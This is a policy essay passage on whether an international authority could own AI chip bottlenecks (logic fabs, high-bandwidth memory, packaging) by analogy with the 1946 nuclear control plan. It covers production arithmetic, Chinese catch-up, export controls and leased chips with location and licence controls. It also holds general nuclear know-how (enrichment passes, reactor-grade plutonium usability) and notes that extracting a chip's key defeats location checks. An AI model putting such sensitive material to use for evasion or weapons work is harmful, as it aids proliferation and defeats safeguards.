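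This is changing, at least for the newest processes. In March 2026 The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated AI would take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's three-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, which also cover five-nanometre wafers and count only four designers' accelerators. TSMC's overall revenue has shifted in the same direction. According to SemiAnalysis' *Apple TSMC the partnership that built*, smartphones fell from 46 to 29 per cent of revenue, while high-performance computing, which includes server and PC processors as well as accelerators, rose from 36 to 58 per cent.

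The same market shows how well the board's phrase about subtle alterations fits a logic fab. SemiAnalysis noted that weak demand for phones frees wafers for accelerators. It calculated that moving a quarter of the three-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones to accelerators would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or 1.5 million more of Google's. A government that seized a phone-chip fab could likewise switch its wafers to accelerators.

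### From wafers to accelerators

To estimate how many accelerators one fab could make, suppose it finishes 20,000 three-nanometre wafers a month, about 15 per cent of the roughly 133,000 a month that Epoch AI estimates TSMC shipped at the end of 2025. Suppose also that each processor die covers 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area a scanner can print at once, and that each accelerator uses two dies and eight memory stacks.

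Epoch AI's method leaves a 3-millimetre rim of the 300-millimetre wafer unused, so the usable radius r is 147 millimetres. A common approximation for the number of dies of area A is:

dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

The first term divides the usable area by the area of a die and gives 84.9. The second subtracts about 23.1 for the incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves 62. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 per cent of dies work in advanced processes, so the example uses 65 per cent. It also assumes that 95 per cent of packages survive assembly, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the more mature version of TSMC's process.

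| Step | Calculation | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies printed | 20,000 × 62 | 1,240,000 |
| Dies that work | 1,240,000 × 65% | 806,000 |
| Packages started | 806,000 ÷ 2 | 403,000 |
| Finished accelerators | 403,000 × 95% | about 383,000 |

If half the dies worked, the fab would produce about 295,000 accelerators a month, and at 85 per cent about 500,000. At the middle yield estimate, it would produce 4.6 million a year, nearly a quarter of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Even one medium-sized fab would easily meet the board's standard of "suitable quality and quantity", provided someone could package the dies.

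Packaging is the tighter limit. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on a thin base, which is also cut from a 300-millimetre wafer. Two dies of 800 square millimetres and eight stacks of 11 by 11 millimetres cover 2,568 square millimetres. With small gaps between them, they need a base about 53 millimetres on each side, and roughly 16 of these fit on a wafer. The fab's 403,000 packages would therefore need about 25,000 packaging wafers a month. At the end of 2025 TSMC could process between 65,000 and 75,000 a month, so the fab would use more than a third of that capacity.

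If TSMC devoted 70,000 packaging wafers a month to this accelerator, it would need 2.24 million working dies, or about 56,000 logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC was shipping about 325,000 leading-edge logic wafers a month, nearly six times as many. Packaging capacity would therefore have limited TSMC to turning about a sixth of its leading-edge wafers into large accelerators.

Real fabs divide their output among different products. If the example fab used 11 per cent of its wafers for accelerators, as the industry did in 2025, it would make about 42,000 accelerators a month and use the other 17,800 wafers for phones, PCs and other products. If it used 60 per cent, it would make about 230,000 accelerators a month.

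### Memory and packaging

The four designers bought about 90 per cent of high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and 97 per cent in the last quarter. Three firms make it, and the largest has 57 per cent of the market. *Artificial Intelligence* gives the market a concentration score of 4,174, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares (a monopoly would score 10,000). This implies that the other two firms have about 22 and 21 per cent, so buying any one of the three without the others would be a poor purchase for an authority.

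American export controls have tested how quickly control of this memory works. The United States restricted sales to China from December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the share of world supply going to buyers other than the four designers fell from 36 per cent in the last quarter of that year to 15 per cent in the next. The effect was fast, although the estimate includes some error and some buyers outside China. But Chinese firms had seen the controls coming. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped them around 7 million memory stacks that December, enough for up to 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators, which use four stacks each. A treaty that took years to negotiate would give every government time to stockpile memory or any other component it could store.

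Owning the memory fabs would also put more civilian production under the authority's control than the sales figures indicate. The three firms make both high-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory for phones and computers, and can shift capacity between them. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so decisions about AI affect laptop prices. An authority could try to avoid controlling civilian production by owning only the plants that stack and test the dies, and buying the dies from private fabs.

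Advanced packaging has a similarly narrow market but a more dominant supplier, TSMC, which has about 90 per cent of it. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield for frontier accelerators. The four designers used 98 to 99 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, and have used 83 to 86 per cent since then. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* concludes that packaging and memory, rather than logic, were the main limits on accelerator production in 2025. If the authority stopped packaging, deliveries would stop in about two months, except from stocks, which can be large. Nvidia reportedly held some 700,000 finished H200 accelerators at the end of 2025.

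Packaging, however, is probably easier to replace than a logic fab. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. A newcomer without TSMC's experience would be slower, but the expansion shows that companies can add packaging lines quickly. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that 28 per cent of the world's capacity in 2026 would be "CoWoS-like", meaning processes similar to CoWoS. It also expected a future Apple phone chip to use a related form of packaging and compete for some of the same capacity, so this stage may not remain almost exclusively an AI business.

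### Designs and finished chips

Chip design would count as dangerous under the board's test, since the board put research on atomic explosives on its dangerous list. But it is a weak candidate for ownership. Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of accelerators, but AMD sells its own, and Broadcom helps large data-centre operators such as Google design theirs. If an authority bought Nvidia, experienced engineers could leave for its competitors or for another country. Designs are also files that someone can copy, and satellites cannot identify a design office. The authority could decide what went into Nvidia's future chips, including any hardware-enabled controls, but not what other firms designed.

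The chip authority could instead own only the finished accelerators, buying each one as it left the packaging line. The board proposed a similar rule for fissile material, which would remain the Authority's property even when others used it. This approach would not affect phone and PC chips and would apply from the first day. But because the chip authority would not run the plants, it would depend on their operators or on inspectors to learn how many chips had left. The board wanted the Authority to run the dangerous plants partly to avoid this dependence.

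### One stage or several

Packaging best matches the features that made uranium attractive to the board. One firm dominates it, nearly all of its output goes to AI, the most powerful accelerators need it, and its owner could stop new supplies within months. High-bandwidth memory comes second because it has three suppliers and is closely tied to ordinary memory. Logic fabs are harder to replace than either, but at the 2025 product mix, an authority that owned them would have taken over roughly nine wafers for other products for every one used in the four designers' accelerators.

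The board would probably have considered ownership of packaging alone inadequate. It refused to leave mines under national control merely because ore needs further processing, and the same reasoning applies to dies that still need packaging. A state that broke the agreement would have private suppliers of dies and memory, perhaps on its own soil, and would need to build only packaging plants.

If the authority owned packaging, memory and logic, that state would have to replace all three, but it could build the plants in parallel, so the delay would be only as long as the slowest stage took. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing packaging took two years, memory three and logic five. Owning all three would then delay the state by five years, the same as owning logic alone. The extra stages would help more with detection. If other governments had an even chance of spotting each secret plant,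 and the chances were independent, they would have an 87.5 per cent chance of spotting at least one of three. But a treaty can provide much of that benefit by banning unregistered plants at every stage, without the authority buying the registered ones.

The authority could therefore reasonably own advanced packaging, and perhaps memory stacking, while monitoring logic fabs and sales of lithography machines. This would give it control of a stage that every frontier accelerator passes through today, while keeping it out of most of the phone and PC business. Logic fabs would remain under national control, so the value of this arrangement would depend on how long a seceding state needed to build its own packaging lines.

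Some AI chips would never pass through the authority's plants. Graphics cards for gaming use ordinary memory and simpler packaging, and can still run and train smaller models. A few companies sell accelerators that keep their working data on the processor die and need no high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and their draft treaty sets its limits by the total computing power of a cluster instead. It requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. An authority that owned only packaging would also need such a rule. Otherwise, buyers would have a reason to build large clusters from chips it did not make.

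## How long chip production will stay concentrated

Owning a bottleneck gives control only while the bottleneck lasts. The Board of Consultants wanted arrangements that would stay valid for "the next decade or two" and could be adjusted afterwards, and it thought that controlling uranium and thorium alone would be enough for that period. If another material ever became usable, the Board expected that adding it to a working system would be far easier than setting up the system had been. It was less confident about enrichment plants, which it thought would probably always be as bulky and power-hungry as those at Oak Ridge, though it warned that this was "not a law of nature".

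### Smaller enrichment plants

The forecast about uranium has held for eighty years. The board also wrote that fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, could not be maintained on earth in the foreseeable future. Six years later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, but a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered it too.

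Enrichment plants changed much sooner. After the war, Soviet engineers and captured German and Austrian scientists developed a light, simple centrifuge, and by the early 1960s the Soviet Union was using centrifuges on an industrial scale. A single pass through a centrifuge can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 1.2, so reaching bomb grade takes about 40 passes, compared with more than 1,600 by diffusion. Each machine handles very little gas, so a plant needs thousands of them, but they fit into an ordinary industrial hall and use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion uses for the same amount of enrichment.

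More states then learned to enrich uranium. By the late 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had large diffusion plants. West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Pakistan, India, Brazil, Iran and North Korea have since enriched uranium with centrifuges. Pakistan used designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European plant.

An international body that owned only the diffusion plants would have lost its monopoly on uranium enrichment once others could build centrifuges, though it might have kept control if it had also owned the uranium mines. A chip authority would own only plants or machines, the kind of asset in the 1946 scheme that became obsolete fastest.

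Acheson's committee also overestimated how long a rival would need to build an atomic bomb. In its letter introducing the Acheson–Lilienthal report, it seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could do so within five years. The Soviet Union, helped by spies in the Manhattan Project, tested a bomb less than three and a half years later.

### Leading-edge logic outside China

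In May 2026 TSMC was making chips with a two-nanometre process and planned to introduce a 1.4-nanometre one in 2028, according to TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough*. Samsung and Intel both began volume production of two-nanometre-class processes in 2025. In July 2025 Samsung agreed to make $16.5 billion of chips for Tesla, while Intel used its new process mainly for its own processors. Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, made its first two-nanometre test transistors that July and was aiming for volume production in 2027.

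If these three firms succeed, a chip authority would have more owners to buy out or monitor. But all three print their finest layers on ASML's machines, and their fabs are in the United States or allied countries. Their progress would weaken TSMC's dominance without giving any country outside that group its own supply of chips. Of the countries outside it, only China has a serious prospect of developing its own supply.

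### What China can make

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no EUV machines. It prints its finest layers with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, exposing the wafer several times for each one, which makes production slower, more expensive and more error-prone. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin accelerators. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, July 2026) describes a teardown of a phone processor made with repeated DUV exposures. The density was still improving, but the chip was much less efficient than foreign ones.

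China plans to make up for some of this with volume. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a target of 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, up from fewer than 20,000, and a further 500,000 by 2030. These appear to be monthly figures, since Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes the first target as 100,000 wafers a month. If China met the 2030 target, it would exceed the 325,000 leading-edge wafers a month that TSMC was shipping at the end of 2025, though each Chinese wafer would have fewer transistors.

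Yields are a weakness. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend accelerators, reduced its dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres between its 2025 and 2026 models, probably so that more of them would work. If there were 0.3 defects per square centimetre, which is an invented figure, the change would raise the yield from 14 to 30 per cent.

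Even at a 30 per cent yield, one wafer would provide enough dies for about 20 of the new accelerators, which use two each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million of these accelerators in 2026. That would take some 4,300 wafers a month, less than a quarter of a capacity of 20,000. The supply of wafers from SMIC is therefore probably not Huawei's main constraint.

Memory is the tighter limit. Of the 1.5 million Ascend accelerators of all types that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 would contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use slower memory similar to that in phones, and the rest would depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. In its forecast, the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands so quickly that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory shrinks from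 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplied together, these figures give Nvidia an advantage in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese memory.

How long each stage of production stays concentrated affects which one an authority should own. Memory and packaging have the advantage that so much of their output goes to AI, but China is likely to catch up in memory sooner than in logic, and Huawei has already designed an accelerator that doesn't use high-bandwidth memory. China may also catch up sooner in packaging. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of each accelerator by 2028, while SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. It is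 uncertain whether Huawei's suppliers can do this with acceptable yields. Owning leading-edge logic would bring far more phone and PC production under the authority, but the authority would probably keep its lead for longer.

The overall gap between Huawei and Nvidia is very large for now. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would match the rated performance of a group of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or at 6 per cent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It projected that Huawei's output would still fall from 4 per cent of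 Nvidia's computing power in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

Other forecasts are more favourable to China. According to Forkast, Bernstein Research expects Chinese production of AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028. This forecast and Epoch AI's could both be right, since China could meet its own demand while producing far less computing power than Nvidia sells worldwide. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought forward its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Huawei later plans to stack layers of transistors, and claims that within five years this will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip of this kind in 2030, two years after Nvidia starts stacking denser layers from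 TSMC.

### Chinese lithography machines

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the main obstacle to a Chinese leading-edge fab. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype of the light source for one. It claimed that 90 per cent of the components were Chinese and promised a commercial version in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) reported that the prototype's performance was far below what a fab needs and that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suggested that such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that its export restrictions were futile.

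Ahn also recalled that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of its use in mass production. That may be changing, as DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) described the programme as moving towards limited commercial use. The machines are intended for 28-nanometre chips, several generations behind the leading edge, but SMIC makes its best chips on more refined machines of the same general type. A reliable Chinese version would make it harder to pressure SMIC by withholding foreign machines and spare parts.

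A more ambitious project is under way in Shenzhen, where former ASML engineers helped build a prototype EUV machine, partly from second-hand components, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The prototype, completed in early 2025, fills almost an entire factory floor. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip at the time of the investigation. The mirrors are especially difficult to make and align, and the German firm Carl Zeiss takes months to do so for ASML's machines. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

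These dates refer to different achievements. A prototype that prints one working chip is far from a machine that prints thousands of wafers a week with few faults. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers were not using EUV in volume production until about 2019. If the Shenzhen project took as long, its machines would reach volume production in about 2038. China could be faster, because it knows that the method works and has hired people who helped to develop it. Epoch AI expects Chinese advanced lithography only after 2030, which fits both the insiders' target and the Korean experts' scepticism.

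A different kind of machine could also provide a way around EUV. Canon has offered nanoimprint machines, which press the pattern into the film like a stamp, since 2023. Substrate, an American start-up, announced in 2025 that it was developing X-ray lithography. No company is known to use either method for volume production of leading-edge logic. But the Manhattan Project also considered the centrifuge and put it aside, and it later became the main method of enriching uranium, so an authority that owned ASML would have to follow ASML's competitors closely.

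### How much export controls delay a rival

Export controls are the closest existing test of what a chip authority could achieve by refusing to supply a country. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and in 2022 it widened its own restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's accelerators trail Nvidia's by three to four years and will until at least 2030. It attributes much of this gap to SMIC's lack of advanced lithography, but the controls cannot have caused all of it, because Nvidia and TSMC were already ahead.

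Huawei has obtained foreign chips despite the export controls. A teardown of its leading accelerator of 2025 found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The controls have also reduced Huawei's competition at home. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that Huawei expected its revenue from AI processors to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in a year. Huawei can spend some of that money on domestic suppliers to replace the foreign ones.

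Selling chips to China would slow this replacement but would give China computing power immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates, according to TrendForce, that exporting three million Nvidia H200 accelerators in 2026 would provide computing power that China could not match with a year of its own production until at least 2028 or 2029. A chip authority would face the same trade-off with any country that refused to join.

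### Accelerators already sold

An owner of the fabs would not control the accelerators already sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates their total computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to 8 January 2026 and says these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice as much as New York City. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and that it does not subtract chips that are no longer in use.

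The total is growing quickly. If Nvidia alone adds 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the stock will exceed 38 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a steady rate of that size, the chips from all previous years together have only two thirds of the computing power of the current year's production:

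1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + 1/2.5³ + … = 2/3

The stock of older chips soon becomes unimportant if production keeps growing, so it matters most if an authority tries to slow AI down. If the authority took over at the end of 2026 and limited production to 10 million H100-equivalents a year, the older chips would make up most of the world's computing power for almost four years, unless many of them wore out first.

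The authority would have to deal with powerful owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China has received about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022, counting chips made there. If it held the same share of the world's stock in January 2026, it had around 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei is likely to produce in all of 2026.

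### Fewer chips for the same result

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. They measured how well models predicted text, not how dangerous they were, so the computation needed for a particular dangerous capability could fall at a quite different rate.

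Suppose training a certain dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today. If the number needed halves every eight months, it would fall to 10,000 in about 27 months, or in 17 to 47 months across the range of halving times. Koopmanschap and Barten consider 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, to be roughly the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect. Within a few years, then, a group could train the model with a tiny fraction of the accelerators already sold, in a building that satellites might miss, and ownership of the fabs would do little to stop it.

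Running a finished model is also getting cheaper. V4, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is designed to use only about 37 billion of its up to one trillion parameters at a time, according to Tom's Hardware. Software can matter as much as the model's design. Epoch AI notes that the program used to run a model can change its speed more than tenfold on identical chips. But good software takes time to develop, and Huawei's remains far behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators but could not finish, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

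More efficient methods help everyone, including the authority's customers, so they don't necessarily change who has the most capable AI. Concentrated production is therefore better at keeping a rival behind than at permanently denying it a given capability.

### When a rival would catch up

A rough calculation can show how long a production monopoly might last against a country outside it. Let Nvidia's output stand for the authority's and Huawei's for the rival's. In 2026 the rival produces 0.88 ÷ 23, or about 3.8 per cent, of the authority's computing power. The time it takes to reach a target percentage is:

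years = ln(target ÷ starting percentage) ÷ ln(rival's growth ÷ authority's growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and growth is the factor by which output multiplies each year. If the rival's output triples every year while the authority's grows 2.5-fold, the industry's recent annual rate, the rival reaches a tenth of the authority's output after ln(10 ÷ 3.8) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2.5), or 5.3 years.

| Case | Starting point | Rival's yearly growth | Authority's yearly growth | Years to a tenth | Years to a quarter |
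|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival doubles, authority keeps the industry's pace | 3.8% in 2026 | 2 | 2.5 | Never | Never |
| Rival triples, authority keeps the industry's pace | 3.8% in 2026 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Rival triples, authority doubles | 3.8% in 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Rival doubles, authority freezes output | 3.8% in 2026 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Rival has only its own memory | 1% in 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 6.8 | 9.6 |

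Tripling every year probably overstates the rival's growth. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or roughly double its output every year from 2026. The last row is close to Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei without foreign memory, but it extends that forecast well beyond 2028, when it becomes much less reliable.

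Nvidia and Huawei are also imperfect stand-ins for the authority and China. Nvidia accounts for as much as two thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), so an authority that supplied every designer would start with a larger lead than Nvidia's. China also has producers besides Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone.

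How long the authority's lead lasts depends as much on its policy as on the rival's progress. A rival that doubles its output every year never catches up with an authority that grows at the industry's pace, but if the authority's output stays flat, the rival reaches a quarter of it in under three years. An authority that limited production to slow AI would therefore shorten its own lead, unless the rival had joined and accepted the same limits.

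Negotiations would use up some of the lead before the authority existed. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward their first drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965, five years before it came into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and came into force in 1997, four years after the first states signed it. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in under three years, but thirty years later it is still not in force. Negotiators of a fab treaty would also have to agree on the purchase of the fabs, and none of these earlier treaties required buying factories.

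If talks on a chip authority began in 2027 and took as long as those on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the authority could open in about 2032. That is two years after the date insiders gave for the Shenzhen machine's first chips, and about four years before the end of the decade in which the Korean experts expect no viable Chinese machine. By then, a rival that had tripled its output every year while the industry kept its pace would have reached a tenth of the authority's output. If the authority then froze production and the rival doubled its output each year, the rival would reach a quarter of the authority's output about sixteen months later.

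## Denatured fissile material and leased chips with built-in controls

An international authority that owned the fabs would still not control what customers did with the chips. The Board of Consultants faced a similar problem with reactor fuel, since it wanted states and companies to run some power reactors. It proposed leasing them fuel that was hard to turn into bombs. A chip authority could similarly lease out accelerators with built-in controls.

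### Fuel on lease

A state that wanted a power reactor would submit its design to the Atomic Development Authority, obtain a licence and lease denatured fuel, according to the licensing chapter of Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The Authority would still own the fuel, so it could set the conditions of use, and the lease would give its staff access to the reactor. The reactor was to have no place for extra uranium or thorium, which neutrons could turn into new fissile material. It would also need refuelling from time to time, so a state that broke the terms would eventually run out of fuel.

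The United States had a similar arrangement at home. Until Congress changed the law in 1964, the federal government owned all the fissile material in the country, and power companies leased their fuel from the government.

The board accepted that denatured fuel could be misused, and guessed that turning one reactor's fuel into a few bombs would take two or three years. By the methods known in 1946, nobody could make an effective bomb without first removing the denaturant, but the board thought future methods might change this. It gave this possibility as an example of why the line between safe and dangerous activities would "not stay fixed". It also asked how the Authority could take an activity back from national hands once it proved dangerous, but proposed no procedure.

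### How well denaturing worked

The short passage on denaturing drew a lot of attention. Time magazine called it the "heart & soul" of the report, because the plan involved distributing the supposedly harmless material freely. The board had kept the denaturant's identity secret, so General Groves called together Manhattan Project scientists. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium, signed a clarification that appeared on 9 April in the State Department's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

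The scientists wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. The denaturant was another isotope of the same element, so to remove it a state would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, but smaller. Building the plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a state that already had a plant would need only months. They therefore thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They also conceded that denaturing some materials would make bombs much less effective but not impossible.

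Uranium-238 is the denaturant for uranium-235. A bomb needs a chain reaction that runs on fast neutrons and finishes before the material blows itself apart. Uranium-238 absorbs some of these neutrons and slows others down, so the more of it there is, the more material a bomb needs, until a bomb becomes impossible. A reactor can work with slow neutrons, which split uranium-235 so readily that fuel containing only a few per cent of it is enough. The IAEA treats uranium as directly usable in weapons above 20 per cent uranium-235.

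How much work it takes to undo the dilution depends on the equipment. To enrich fuel from 20 to 90 per cent uranium-235, a plant has to multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 36. Gaseous diffusion needs about 840 passes, half as many as when starting from natural uranium, and the plant has to process only about a twenty-eighth as much uranium for the same amount of uranium-235. Centrifuges need about 20 passes.

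Iran shows how short the delay can become once a state has its own enrichment plants. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from enough material for one bomb. By July 2024 Iran had better centrifuges and a stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, and the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put the time at one or two weeks. Dilution is still useful where a state has no enrichment plants or does not want to cheat. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

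Dilution with uranium-238 also has a drawback, because a reactor turns some of the uranium into plutonium. For this reason, the board wanted no extra uranium in power reactors, but the denaturant in the fuel would have been uranium. A modern reactor with an output of a million kilowatts, the top of the range the board considered, makes roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year.

Denaturing proved less effective for plutonium. The denaturant would be plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. This isotope emits neutrons spontaneously, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion, but it does not prevent an explosion as enough uranium-238 does. Weapon designers can use almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes, though some are less convenient or efficient, according to a passage in CCNR's *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear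 Explosives*, a collection of quotations from a Canadian anti-nuclear group.

The best-known evidence is a 1962 underground test in Nevada. The United States used what it called reactor-grade plutonium, and the test succeeded with a yield below 20 kilotons, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The defence analyst Gregory Jones recounts in *1962 Nuclear Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium?* (2013) that the government declassified the test in 1977 and released more details in 1994, including that the plutonium came from Britain.

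The department has not published the plutonium's isotopic mix, so people still disagree about what the test proved. In 1962 American officials called any plutonium with more than 7 per cent plutonium-240 reactor-grade. They later moved the boundary to about 19 per cent, and plutonium from modern power reactors usually contains more than 20 per cent. Sceptics think the test material was close to weapons grade. *Proving a Negative*, a pro-nuclear blog post from Atomic Insights, argues, for example, that Britain's first power station of this type without a military role did not open until mid-1962, so the plutonium would have come from fuel that had spent little time in a reactor.

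Alexander DeVolpi also considers the concern about reactor-grade plutonium unjustified and accuses the department of being evasive about the test's yield. Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, blames the belief that such plutonium is useless for weapons on a part of the nuclear industry that wants to burn it as fuel.

If the plutonium was only just above the old 7 per cent limit, the test is weak evidence about fuel from a modern reactor. But the IAEA treats plutonium of nearly any isotopic mix as directly usable in weapons, exempting only material that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, a rare isotope that gives off a great deal of heat. Denatured plutonium would probably have inconvenienced a state with skilled weapon designers but not stopped it.

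### Controls for a leased accelerator

Denaturing was possible because bombs and reactors need somewhat different properties from the same metal. Dangerous and ordinary uses of AI chips differ less in what they need from the hardware, so most proposals add a lock that the chip doesn't need for ordinary work.

The simplest proposals only check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

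greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after two milliseconds came from no more than 300 kilometres away. A chip can seem further away by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem closer. Satellite positioning is more precise but easier to fake, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The timing method depends on the chip's secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

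Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed five kinds of location check. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only physical inspections and these timed messages were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than the messages did. CSET estimates that the messages can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

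A second type of control, called offline licensing, makes the chip stop working unless its user regularly obtains a new licence. The regulator signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature itself, so it needs no permanent connection to the internet. James Petrie proposed in 2024 that manufacturers could add a basic version to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. He acknowledged that without changes to the hardware, someone with physical access could still defeat this version, though perhaps not reliably on thousands of chips.

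The length of the licence affects how much computing a state could do with seized chips. Suppose a state seizes a million leased accelerators whose 90-day licences have expiry dates spread evenly over the next 90 days. They have an average of 45 days left, or 45 million chip-days in total. A training run that uses 100,000 accelerators for 90 days takes 9 million chip-days, so the state could complete five such runs before the last licence expired. With weekly licences it would have only 3.5 million chip-days, too few for one run. But weekly licences would leave honest customers with little time if a renewal failed.

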